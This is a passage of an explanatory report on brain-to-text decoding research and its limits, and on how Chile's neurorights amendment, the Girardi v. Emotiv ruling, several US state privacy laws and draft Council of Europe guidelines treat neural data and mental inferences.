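Brain2Qwerty v2 uses only MEG. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The average word error rate was 39%, and the best participant's was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. According to InfoQ (2026), one network predicts characters from the signal, a second groups them into words, and a language model writes the final sentence.

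These volunteers were all moving their fingers, so the results concern performed movement, not silent thought. The Next Web points out that many people who most need such a system cannot type. Its article also says that the system produces no text until a typing session ends, but Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) says that v2 can decode in real time. The article may be describing the first version on this point, since it also says that the system needs the time of each keystroke, which v2 does not need.

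### How a language model fills the gaps

Many of these decoders combine two judgements. The brain signal indicates how well each candidate word or sentence fits the recording, and a language model indicates how likely it is as language. In simplified form:

score of a sentence = fit to the brain signal + λ × log(probability of the sentence)

The weight λ determines how much the language model's probabilities count. They play the same part as the prior probability in Poldrack's use of Bayes' theorem, so a strong expectation can easily outweigh a weak signal. Suppose a patient means "Please pass the wallet", and the signal fits "wallet" five times as well as "water". If the language model gives "water" 30 times the probability of "wallet" and both sources count equally, "water" comes out six times as likely, and the output is a fluent, plausible sentence that the patient didn't mean.

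Jayalath and Parker Jones measured what each part contributes. They took MEG recordings of a person listening to speech and assembled the responses to individual words into short sentences that a patient might need. The decoder had a vocabulary of 92 words and five recordings of each word.

| Input to the decoder | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Brain signal alone | 74.3% |
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
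| Language model and brain signal | 36.6% |
| Language model and brain signals shuffled between words | 88.3% |
| Language model and noise | 97.1% |

The brain signal clearly contributes, because the right recordings roughly halved the language model's errors and the wrong ones added to them. But the result also depended on the language model's prompt. The error rate was 55.2% with a generic prompt and 36.6% with one describing the patient's situation, using the same brain data. A prompt describing a suspect under questioning would presumably make incriminating sentences more likely in the same way.

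### Decoders that do as well on noise

Some published systems appear to have used no brain information. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined models that generate text from the EEG of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They trained and tested the models on the EEG, then did the same with random numbers.

One model scored 13.7 out of 100 when given EEG and 14.2 when given noise, on a measure of how many of its words match the correct text. Earlier studies had reported much higher scores because they used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words each time it predicts the next one. With teacher forcing, this model scored 39.3 on EEG and 39.7 on noise.

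Without teacher forcing, the model's output could be fluent but unrelated to what the person had read. One person read a review that called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous. From that person's EEG, the model wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." When given noise instead of EEG, it wrote that a man had studied at the University of Virginia.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on the same reading data and again found no reliable difference between their results on EEG and on noise. They then used 128 electrodes to record EEG from people silently recalling sentences they had just read. The models' outputs correlated with the meaning of the correct sentence at 0.09 to 0.17 when the input was EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 when it was noise. This suggests that EEG contains a little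 information about silently recalled sentences. But participants repeated the same sentences across sessions, so the models may have recognised familiar sentences without being able to decode new ones.

*Brain-CLIPLM* gives a more optimistic account of the reading data, reporting that EEG can yield keywords specific to a sentence, beyond what a language model would guess. It argues that researchers should aim for keywords instead of whole sentences. Both findings could be right if the signal is too weak to recover a whole sentence but strong enough to make some keywords more likely than others.

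Testing with simple noise can miss other shortcuts. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used MEG and EEG to decode words that people heard or read. The network received a whole sentence at once, as three-second pieces of signal, one starting at each word. Neighbouring pieces overlapped, which revealed the time between words. That timing is a clue to the words themselves, because "the" takes less time to say than "yesterday".

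Jayalath and Parker Jones applied this method to MEG recordings of a person listening to speech, with 50 possible words. It was right 22.3% of the time with real MEG and 22.0% with a synthetic signal that kept the overlap but contained no brain activity. When the network classified each word separately, accuracy on real MEG fell to 9.5%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing. A similar check suggested that timing explains little of the first Brain2Qwerty's performance.

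Researchers should therefore measure how the whole system scores when its input contains no brain information. They should train and test it on artificial signals with the same length and timing as the real ones, using the same language model and prompt. They should also run a control that pairs real recordings with the wrong sentences. The system must never receive the correct words while it generates text. Only the improvement over these controls is evidence of decoding from the brain.

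### What separates these results from a headband

Consumer headbands record a poor signal. Brain2Qwerty made more than twice as many errors with laboratory EEG as with MEG, and a headband has fewer electrodes and usually no gel. Using data from 723 people, d'Ascoli and colleagues also found EEG harder to decode than MEG. Work in 2025 and 2026 has improved decoding from MEG much more clearly than from EEG, but MEG still requires a room-sized scanner.

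Decoding language from fMRI now takes little more than one hour of a person's cooperation, down from 16. Decoding what someone types still takes many hours, since Brain2Qwerty v2 used ten hours of recordings from each person. Its accuracy improves by roughly the same amount each time the data double, so each further gain takes more recording than the last. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) similarly found that adding hours from each person helped more than adding people.

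The need for many hours of recordings to train a decoder may protect consumers less than it seems to. Someone who types all day in EEG headphones produces many hours of recordings, and the computer already has the matching text, so a company would not have to persuade anyone to lie in a scanner. The weak signal would probably still prevent the company from decoding sentences.

Most decoders also work only on a restricted task. *MEG2text* (2026) uses a test in which the system is given the time a listener heard each word and has to rank 50 candidates. Brain2Qwerty v2 no longer needs keystroke times, and Kunz and colleagues expanded the vocabulary for inner speech to 125,000 words, but both still require a person to type or imagine a sentence on purpose.

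Calibrating a decoder to a new person is becoming easier. Duke University's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* reports that pooling implant data from several patients improved a shared speech decoder, and UTHealth Houston describes adapting a decoder trained on one patient to another. These methods need less data from the new person, but they still need some. An EEG decoder may also need recalibrating for the same person on another day. Zhang, Bao and colleagues found that EEG recordings were more alike when they came from the same person on the same day, and that imagining the same sentence made them only slightly more similar.

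## What did Chile's neurorights reform change?

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered a headset maker to delete a user's brain data. But the amendment leaves the detailed rules to ordinary laws, which Congress has not passed. No Chilean authority is clearly responsible for checking consumer headsets or the scores they produce.

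### Five proposed rights

The idea came from Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University. About a decade ago, his team used lasers to alter neural activity in a mouse, which made it hallucinate and let the researchers control its behaviour. In La Prensa's *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, an interview from August 2026, Yuste recalls fearing that someone might do the same to people. He later led the Morningside group of doctors, ethicists, neuroscientists and engineers, and founded the Neurorights Foundation.

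Guido Girardi, a Chilean senator, began working with Yuste in 2019, as Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) recount in *Neuroderechos en Chile*. In October 2020 Girardi and four other senators proposed a constitutional amendment based on five rights from Yuste's group:

- mental privacy, including control over data from one's own brain
- personal identity and autonomy, which technology should not disrupt
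- free will and self-determination, without hidden manipulation
- fair access to technology that enhances mental abilities
- protection from bias in algorithms and automated decisions

Mental privacy is the right most directly about mental inference. The rights to identity and free will matter mainly for devices that stimulate the brain, like the lasers in Yuste's experiment. In the debates before the vote, Girardi said the amendment was meant to protect the psyche, "the last frontier" of the human being (Taipei Times, 2021).

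### What the amendment protects

None of the five rights appears by name in the final text. Belisario and colleagues explain that legislators had trouble defining terms such as "mind" and "thoughts", and settled for more general wording. The Senate approved the reform by 39 votes to none. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle by 143 to none, with one abstention.

Law 21.383 added a paragraph to article 19, number 1, of the constitution, a provision that already guaranteed the right to life and to physical and mental integrity. The first sentence of the new paragraph, printed in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and "physical and mental integrity". The second requires legislators to set "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for the use of science and technology on people, and to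 protect especially "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

Information coming from brain activity is a broader category than raw recordings and could well include a focus score calculated from EEG. But the category depends on the information's source, so it probably excludes a watch's stress score, which comes from the pulse, even though that score is also a conclusion about the wearer's mind. It probably also excludes most inferences from gaze. People who object to either kind of inference would have to rely on the constitution's older guarantees of integrity and privacy.

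The amendment also contains no consent rule, regulator or penalty. A companion bill, number 13.828-19, was meant to supply the detail. It would require specific informed consent for using neurotechnology and bring it under Chile's law on medical research. La Tercera's *Neurodatos* reports that a Senate committee backed giving neural data the same legal status as organs, so that nobody could trade in the data.

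The Senate passed the bill, but it stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. Belisario and colleagues thought it unlikely to revive, because the president had not renewed its priority status. But according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, a Chamber committee later heard presentations on it, in April 2026, and scheduled another session with experts, including Yuste. No final vote had been reported by late 2026.

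### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi himself brought the first test case. He bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv, and received it on 21 March 2022. To use it, he created an account in Emotiv's cloud and then installed the company's software, accepting its terms both times. He had chosen the free licence instead of the paid one, so he could not export his recordings, all of which Emotiv stored in its cloud.

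Girardi filed a *recurso de protección*, a fast procedure for people who believe someone is violating their constitutional rights. He argued that Emotiv's storage of his brain data exposed him to hacking, re-identification, surveillance and the sale or reuse of that data. He also relied on Chile's 1999 data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted or blocked. Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed their account.

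Emotiv replied that he had given express consent and that the risks he listed were hypothetical and common to any online service. It added that he could have withdrawn his consent at any time, but never asked to and did not answer its emails. Emotiv had anonymised the research data and stored them separately, so it considered them statistics, which the data protection law does not cover.

The Santiago Court of Appeals asked three public bodies for their views. The Institute of Public Health, which regulates medical devices, said the Insight headset did not need its authorisation, and the health ministry agreed. The customs service said the headset did need a customs certificate and that it had found none. On 24 May 2023 the court rejected Girardi's claim.

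The Supreme Court overturned that decision on 9 August 2023. It first considered the 2021 amendment and international agreements on science and human rights, then Emotiv's argument about anonymous data. Chile's law on medical research, Law 20.120, requires prior, express, free and informed consent from anyone who takes part. The court reasoned that Emotiv had gone straight to anonymisation without addressing consent. Accepting terms as a customer does not count as agreeing to research, which requires a separate consent that states the research's purpose.

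The court's second argument was that the authorities should examine a technology that records brain activity before anyone sells it in Chile, because such activity used to be private or a matter for doctors. Emotiv had sold its Insight device without this examination and without all the necessary permits. The court found that Emotiv had violated the rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy. It did not find violations of freedom of conscience or the right to property, which Girardi had also invoked.

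He did not get everything he asked for.

| Girardi's request | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| Emotiv must delete his brain data | Granted, with no further procedure |
| Emotiv must change its privacy policy for users in Chile | No direct order; the health and customs authorities must see that data handling follows the law |
| Emotiv must stop selling the Insight in Chile until it does so | No ban; the same authorities must evaluate the device |

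The ruling is clearest on reuse. A company that wants to use customers' brain recordings for scientific research needs separate consent, even if it removes their names. This matters because EEG itself can help identify a person, as the research on foundation models showed. But the court did not discuss AI models trained on recordings. Emotiv has built EEG foundation models, and it is unclear whether a Chilean court would treat training one as scientific research or as ordinary product development.

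The court also did not decide how the law should treat inferences. Besides recording EEG, the Insight produces performance scores and detects facial expressions. The court ordered the deletion of all information stored from Girardi's use, which presumably included any such scores, but it did not say which scores a company may calculate or how the company may use them while a customer still has an account.

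The judgment also has limited legal force because, under article 3 of Chile's Civil Code, a court's decision binds only in the case it decides. Other judges may find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive, and companies have good reason to heed it, but a later court could rule differently.

### Who checks the headsets?

The court had called for prior review of devices like the Insight, and the Institute of Public Health was the obvious authority to do it. In 2024 the institute evaluated the Insight, as the court had ordered. It concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv offered it for research and personal use and not for diagnosis or treatment, and that it therefore fell outside the institute's ordinary powers. Stanford Law School's article points out that courts can still provide a remedy after something has gone wrong, but that this doesn't give consumer headsets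 a regulator.

A new data protection law, Law 21.719, could fill part of the gap. It creates a Personal Data Protection Agency that can fine companies. The law's definition of sensitive data includes health data, biometric data and a person's biological profile, but does not mention neural data. EEG data stored under a customer's name is personal data, and it would probably count as sensitive if it revealed an illness. A concentration score from headphones is harder to classify, and the agency may have to decide.

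Chile's personal data protection law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and the data protection agency should have been running by 1 June. *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reports that the agency missed that date and that business associations used its absence to argue for a delay. In October a Senate committee backed a bill to postpone the law by one year. The bill left companies' duties unchanged and enlarged the agency's council from three members to five, according to *Protección de datos personales* (Senado de Chile, 2026).

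In November Congress postponed the new data protection law until 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The final version of the postponement brings forward the appointment of the agency's council, and the government hopes the agency will explain how it intends to apply the law before it takes effect, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). Until then the 1999 law applies, and it has no specialised authority to enforce it, so someone in Girardi's position would still have to go to court.

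### Did Chile need the amendment?

Belisario and colleagues consider the amendment redundant. The constitution already protected mental integrity, private life and personal data, and ordinary laws already covered consent to research and medical treatment. In their view, a machine that could read thoughts would threaten the existing right to privacy but would not create a need for a new one, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They also take the near-unanimous votes as a worrying sign that Congress barely debated the matter, and they argue that neurorights have served Chile's politicians better than its citizens.

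*A Situated Approach to Neurorights Legislation in Chile* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a narrower argument. It argues that each country should avoid creating new fundamental rights where its existing law can protect the mind, and that Chile's existing law can do so. Speakers at a Brussels conference in January 2025 took much the same view of existing rights in general, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *What's on your mind?*.

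The Emotiv case, usually cited as proof of the amendment's worth, is weaker evidence than it looks. The court based its most concrete finding, about consent to research, on Law 20.120 of 2006, and the right to privacy it applied also predates the reform. A court could probably have ordered the deletion without the amendment. The amendment did give the court a reason to treat brain data with special care, but the Court of Appeals had the same amendment and still rejected the claim.

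Stanford Law School's article makes a better case for the reform by noting that no earlier Chilean rule gave information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status. That status could matter in a future dispute about scores if a company argued that its customer consented to the recording and that the company owns the score. No court has yet tested the argument.

Other critics worry about medicine, and they object mainly to the companion bill, since the amendment itself regulates no treatment. Belisario and colleagues draw on a 2021 paper by Ruiz and co-authors, who objected that the bill would forbid brain–computer interfaces in patients unable to consent, some of whom might need one to communicate at all. The bill's definition of neurotechnology is also so broad that it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and brain monitoring during surgery. A doctor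 treating a stroke or a severe head injury often can't obtain consent beforehand.

These objections to the bill as drafted are serious, but Congress could address them and still protect people. Law 20.120 already lets a legal representative consent to research on someone's behalf, and the bill could do the same for treatment, with an exception for emergencies. It could also distinguish medical devices from consumer headbands that score their users. Vagueness is harder to fix. Although Chile's constitution has protected information from brain activity since 2021, a company that sells a focus score there still can't look up which rules apply to it.

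### The rest of Latin America

Chile's example has produced many proposals in the region but few laws. The clearest follower is the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, which amended its constitution in December 2023 to protect mental integrity. At the national level, 27 Brazilian senators from across the political spectrum signed a similar proposal, which was before the Senate when Agência Brasil (2024) reported on it.

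In July 2024, Mexican senator Alejandra Lagunes proposed a general law on neurorights and neurotechnology (*Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley*; Lagunes, 2024). Uruguay's proposal was still only a suggestion when the Taipei Times (2023) reported that other countries were looking to Chile. None of these national proposals appears to have become law.

Some of the later texts are more specific than Chile's. Argentina's bill, the *Ley de Protección de la Actividad Cerebral, Privacidad Mental y Neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025), would regulate technology that decodes or interprets neural signals as well as technology that records them. This brings it closer to the question of inference, which the Emotiv ruling left open. A Costa Rican bill would ban all trade in data from measurements of brain activity and put the health ministry in charge. It would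 also let legally authorised third parties consent for people who cannot, a provision that critics of the Chilean bill said it lacked.

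## What do Colorado and other US states protect?

US states have mostly protected neural data by adding it to the "sensitive" data covered by their existing privacy laws, whereas Chile protects brain activity in its constitution. The state laws generally cover EEG, though Colorado's may cover it only when a company uses the recordings to identify people. Most do not treat a watch's stress score as neural data. In September 2026, Delaware and California adopted rules that also cover some inferences, regardless of which sensor they come from.

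### Colorado's nested definitions

Colorado's law was the first. The governor signed it on 17 April 2024, and it took effect on 7 August (Plural, *HB 24-1058*, 2024). In the bill's opening declaration, legislators wrote that health privacy laws already applied to devices in medical settings, but that headbands and other consumer products generally had no such rules (Colorado General Assembly, *House Bill 24-1058*, 2024). They added that users can't choose which neural information they disclose and are unlikely to know what a company could decode from it, now or later. Research on EEG supports that last point, since models can estimate people's age and sex from recordings made for other purposes.

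The law amends the Colorado Privacy Act, under which companies need consent to process sensitive data. They must also document the benefits, risks and safeguards in a data protection assessment, as CSG, the Council of State Governments, explains. Whether these duties apply to a headband depends on three definitions:

- Sensitive data now includes biological data.
- Biological data is data from measuring or analysing a person's body, including its "neural properties", that a company uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". A second sentence adds that biological data "includes neural data".
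- Neural data is information generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, if a device can process it or help to process it. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is all the other nerves.

Lawyers disagree about whether neural data counts as sensitive data when a company never uses it to establish or confirm anyone's identity, as with recordings from a headband that only estimates its wearer's mood. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, reads the law's identification requirement as applying to neural data too, and doubts that the law covers much consumer EEG. The law firm Hunton points out that the definition of neural data contains no such requirement.

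The structure of the statute supports the narrow reading. Legislators added only biological data to the list of sensitive data, and identification is part of how the statute defines biological data. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Protect Privacy of Biological Data*, also names biological data as the addition. Legislators could have listed neural data separately if they had wanted to protect all of it.

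The law's opening declaration names two kinds of data that the law should add, and it attaches the identification clause to biological data but not to neural data. The definition of biological data already mentions neural properties, so the sentence saying that it "includes neural data" would add almost nothing unless it brought in recordings that don't meet the identification clause.

The declaration also states that neural data always contains information that may link it to an identifiable person. A lawyer could argue from this that all neural data passes the test. But the test depends on what a company does or intends to do with the data, and a headband maker that could identify its customers may not intend to.

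The broad reading seems somewhat better, because the narrow one would leave out most of the consumer devices that prompted the law. But the operative text is unclear enough that a company could defend the narrow reading in good faith. An Alabama bill described by the law firm Cooley (2026) copies both of Colorado's definitions almost word for word, but avoids this problem by applying its restrictions to "biological data or neural data".

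On the broad reading, the mood headband's maker must get its customers' consent and carry out an assessment. On the narrow reading, it needs to do neither for the EEG, although recordings stored under a customer's account would still be personal data, which has weaker protection. If the company began using EEG to log customers in, the recordings would be sensitive on either reading. A depression score would probably be sensitive on either reading too, because the Colorado Privacy Act separately protects data that reveals a mental health condition.

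### How the other definitions differ

California, Montana and Connecticut followed Colorado, and Vermont passed its law in 2026.

| State | In effect | Nervous system covered | Main limits | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Perhaps only data used for identification | Get consent |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information | Let users limit certain uses |
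| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects of nerve activity; may bind only companies that handle genetic data | Get consent |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | No express exclusion for inferred data | Get consent |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Central only | No express exclusion for inferred data | Get consent |

California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data, such as an estimate of nervous arousal calculated from the pulse. A focus score calculated from EEG is still neural data, because the company measured the brain to get it.

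California also has a condition that is nearly the reverse of Colorado's. As Victory explains, companies must give sensitive data extra protection only if they use it to infer characteristics about a consumer. A company that merely stored EEG would not meet that condition, but the maker of a mood headband would, because it sells inferences about mood. California therefore protects the headband's wearers more clearly than Colorado does, although it lets the company start without asking them first.

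Montana's definition looks the broadest. It covers anything that neurotechnology captures, including the activity of glial cells, which support nerve cells. But it excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate. Read literally, this exclusion might also apply to changes in the brain's blood oxygen, which fMRI and the Muse Athena's optical sensors measure. The first half of the definition suggests that these changes are covered, because those machines are built to record the brain's response.

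A second problem, which could matter more, is that Montana's legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law but kept its definition of the companies it binds. That definition covers organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data. Victory suspects this was an oversight, but as written, the law may impose no duties on a headband maker that never handles DNA.

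Connecticut's law covers only central nervous system activity, so it clearly includes EEG but probably excludes most other signals. It doesn't expressly exclude inferred information, so someone could argue that it also covers measurements elsewhere in the body that reveal what the brain is doing. However, the phrase "measuring the activity" of the central nervous system makes that argument difficult.

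### Vermont's two laws

Vermont uses Connecticut's definition in a much longer law, which the governor signed on 16 June 2026, according to *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The law, *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), requires consent to process neural data and requires the processing to be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the data was collected.

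Accepting general terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated information does not count as consent. Emotiv argued in the Chilean courts that Guido Girardi had consented by accepting its terms, but that argument would probably fail in Vermont. Customers can also withdraw consent, and the company must then stop processing their data within 15 days. They can ask to see the inferences a company has drawn about them, unless this would reveal a trade secret. A company with a secret scoring formula is likely to raise that objection.

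Companies must also disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. This rule doesn't seem to require a headset maker to disclose that it trains a foundation model on EEG signals, because that isn't a language model. The maker would still need consent if training was incompatible with the purpose it originally disclosed.

Most of the law applies only to businesses that, in the previous year, handled the personal data of at least 35,000 Vermont consumers, handled the sensitive data of at least 3,000, or offered the personal data of at least 3,000 for sale. A start-up whose only Vermont users were 2,000 headband customers would fall below all three thresholds. The provisions on consumer health data have no minimum. They cover any personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or status, so they could apply to a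 small company that used watch data to look for depression.

The Vermont General Assembly also passed H.814, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). It recognises six rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity. It doesn't define these terms, set a consent rule or provide a penalty. According to Cooley, an earlier version would have required companies to delete neural data when people withdrew consent, and would have let individuals sue.

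H.814 instead asks a state advisory council to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027. Chile also adopted broad rights first and left the details for later. But Vermont also has a consumer privacy law that will set enforceable rules on EEG from 2028, even if the council's recommendations lead to no new law.

### Delaware's rule on inferences

Delaware's HB 380 adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data. It also covers inferences drawn from other data when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" something on that list, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

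The list includes pregnancy, sexual orientation, and physical or mental health conditions. A watch company that used heart rate and movement to infer that a customer was pregnant would therefore need consent, even though neither is neural data. A wrong guess would probably count too, because the word "used" suggests that the company's purpose matters more than its accuracy.

It is less clear how the list applies to passing mental states. Boredom, concentration and ordinary bad moods are not on it. Mental health status is, according to McDermott's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, but a company and its customers might disagree about whether a high stress score describes mental health status.

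Even with consent, a company may process sensitive data only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its disclosed purpose. FPF's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that any sale of the data must be strictly necessary for a product or service the customer asked for, and that the company must give clear notice, get consent and keep a record of it for five years.

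HB 380 also regulates companies that pass on personal data for use in important decisions, such as whether to give someone a loan, insurance or a job. Suppose a headset maker sent an employer a worker's focus scores, and the employer refused a promotion because of them. The maker's contract would have to require the employer to tell the worker, describe the data behind the decision and explain how to request a human review. The employer could refuse the review if it was not technically feasible or not in the worker's best interest. This part of the law covers workers, whom consumer privacy laws often leave out.

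Delaware's main thresholds are lower than Vermont's thresholds for personal data in general. The law applies to a company that handles the data of 10,000 Delaware consumers, or of 5,000 if it earns more than a fifth of its revenue from selling personal data. It also applies to third parties of any size that acquire the data from such a company.

### California's ban for employers

Consent is weak protection at work, because an employee who refuses may fear for their job. California's AB 1883, signed on 30 September 2026, therefore bans employers outright from using AI-based workplace surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data, or to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state (final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). The ban on inferring emotions applies to any sensor, including watches and cameras.

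The ban leaves some gaps. Apparently, an employer may not measure workers' attention with EEG but may estimate it from gaze, since attention is not an emotion and gaze is not neural data. An employer that screened workers for depression with EEG would break the law by collecting neural data, but one that used watches might argue that depression is a diagnosis and not an emotional state. The ban protects current employees, so it seems not to cover job applicants.

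The largest gap may be AB 1883's exemption for surveillance tools that employers use "to ensure safety". This makes sense for a device that warns lorry drivers when they are falling asleep, but an employer might also describe monitoring nurses' stress as a safety measure. The text doesn't require that the tool be necessary for safety or that no less intrusive tool be available. A separate exemption for aircraft development and defence work is narrower because it applies only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with federal law or a federal contract.

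CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) includes earlier drafts of the bill that would also have restricted inferences about workers' religious beliefs, disability and veteran status. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed workers' proposed right to sue, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $500 for each violation. The version introduced in early 2026 set the penalty per employee, according to Cooley, but the final text does not. The maximum penalty for monitoring 1,000 workers could therefore be $500 or $500,000, depending on whether it counts as one violation or 1,000. The law gives no starting date, but California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant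 AI and Privacy Developments*, which would be 1 January 2027.

### Proposals in Illinois and New York

Cooley counted nine bills on neural data introduced in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Illinois's SB 2994, as introduced, borrows most of Montana's definition, including its exclusion of pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate. It avoids Montana's apparent mistake by expressly covering companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers or that collect, use or analyse the data.

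The Illinois bill would also restrict employers and health insurers. Employers could not ask for neural data or base employment decisions on it, with some exceptions. Insurers could not use it to decide whom to cover, but they could consider favourable data that a person volunteered. Allowing this could weaken the protection, because if people with good results routinely shared them, insurers might start to suspect everyone who did not.

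New York's proposal, in the companion bills A10008 and S9008, is much narrower. It uses California's definition but would apply only to data brokers, businesses that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Brokers would have to register with the state and delete people's information on request. A headset maker that kept its customers' recordings to itself would have no duties under the proposal.

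The Illinois bill is also unusual in letting people sue, with damages of at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and at least $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Among the laws already passed, Colorado's is enforced by the attorney general and district attorneys, and Vermont's by the attorney general alone. Biometric Update reported that Delaware's original privacy law, passed in 2023, gave consumers no right to sue. A person whose headband maker breaks these laws therefore often depends on a public official to act.

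### Four signals compared

The table applies these rules to an EEG attention score, the muscle signals from a wristband like Meta's, a pupil-size measurement and a watch's stress score. It assumes the company is large enough for the law to apply. For the first five states, it shows whether each signal counts as protected neural data. The last two rows also reflect rules on inferences.

| Law | EEG attention score | Muscle signals | Pupil size | Watch stress score |
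|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Yes on the broad reading; otherwise only if used for identification | Probably treated like EEG | Unclear | Unclear |
| California | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Montana | Yes, but perhaps only if the company handles genetic data | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Connecticut | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Vermont, from 2028 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
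| Delaware, from 2027 | Yes | At least if used to infer a listed trait | At least if used to infer a listed trait | At least if used to infer a listed trait |
| California's ban for employers | Banned | Probably banned | Banned if used to infer emotion | Probably banned |

Muscle signals are the hardest to classify. Meta describes its wristband as reading nerve signals through the muscles, which would make the recordings peripheral neural data in California and Colorado. A company could argue that it measures muscles and only infers what the nerves did, which would take the data outside California's definition. It would have a better argument in Montana, where the law excludes "motor activity".

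Connecticut and Vermont leave out peripheral nerves. This seems simpler, but the nerve cells that drive the hand start in the spinal cord, which is part of the central nervous system. If a wristband can pick out the firing of individual nerve cells, a lawyer could argue that it measures central nervous system activity from the wrist. Victory similarly doubts that data from the central and peripheral nervous systems can be truly separated.

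Read literally, Colorado's law might cover a pupil measurement or a stress score, because peripheral nerves help control pupil size and heart rate and the law doesn't expressly exclude the nerves' physical effects. It might also cover typing, since nerves move the fingers, and Victory warns that treating all typing data as sensitive could be unworkable. The statute doesn't supply a narrower meaning, though a court would probably look for one.

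The differences matter most when two devices estimate the same thing. In Connecticut, a headband's stress score calculated from EEG is neural data, while a watch's stress score calculated from the pulse probably is not. A wearer could reasonably care more about who sees the score than about which signal it came from. Other categories of sensitive data can still cover the watch's score. In Vermont, for example, it would count as consumer health data if the company used it to identify a mental health condition.

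## What rules are the Council of Europe, the EU and the UN setting?

The European Union bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, is drafting guidelines that cover many more kinds of mental inference but will not be binding. Its human-rights specialists think the European Convention on Human Rights already protects the mind, but they disagree about whether that protection is absolute. UN bodies have published recommendations, which do not bind governments either.

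### The draft guidelines on neural data

The Council of Europe oversees Convention 108, a 1981 treaty on personal data whose members include non-European countries such as Argentina and Senegal. In June 2024 two experts, Eduardo Bertoni and Marcello Ienca, presented the Council of Europe's *The privacy and data protection implication of the use of neurotechnology* (2024) to the treaty's committee, which has since been drafting guidelines. The February 2026 version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026), defines three terms that matter for mental inference:

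- Neural data means all personal data derived from someone's brain or nervous system.
- Mental information means information about mental processes, such as thoughts, beliefs, emotions, memories, intentions and cognitive capacities. It can come from neural activity, but also from behaviour, questionnaires or wearable sensors.
- Mental privacy is the part of the right to private life that protects the mind against unlawful or non-consensual access, use, manipulation or disclosure. It covers what others infer about a person as well as what the person has said.

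The definition of neural data does not distinguish the brain and spinal cord from other nerves, so it probably includes signals from a muscle-sensing wristband like Meta's. It also requires the data to be about an identifiable person, so a company could try Emotiv's argument from the Chilean case that anonymised recordings fall outside data protection law. However, the drafters warn that people may be identifiable even in seemingly anonymous neural data.

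Under the draft, a watch's stress score counts as mental information even though it comes from the pulse. Chile's constitution and most of the US state laws do not cover such scores. Most of the draft's recommendations concern neural data, though, so it is unclear how much protection the score would gain in practice. The drafters ask only for "heightened protection" where mental information could reveal sensitive attributes.

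They also present mental privacy as part of the existing right to private life. As with other parts of that right, governments may interfere with it if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

### Four high-risk inferences

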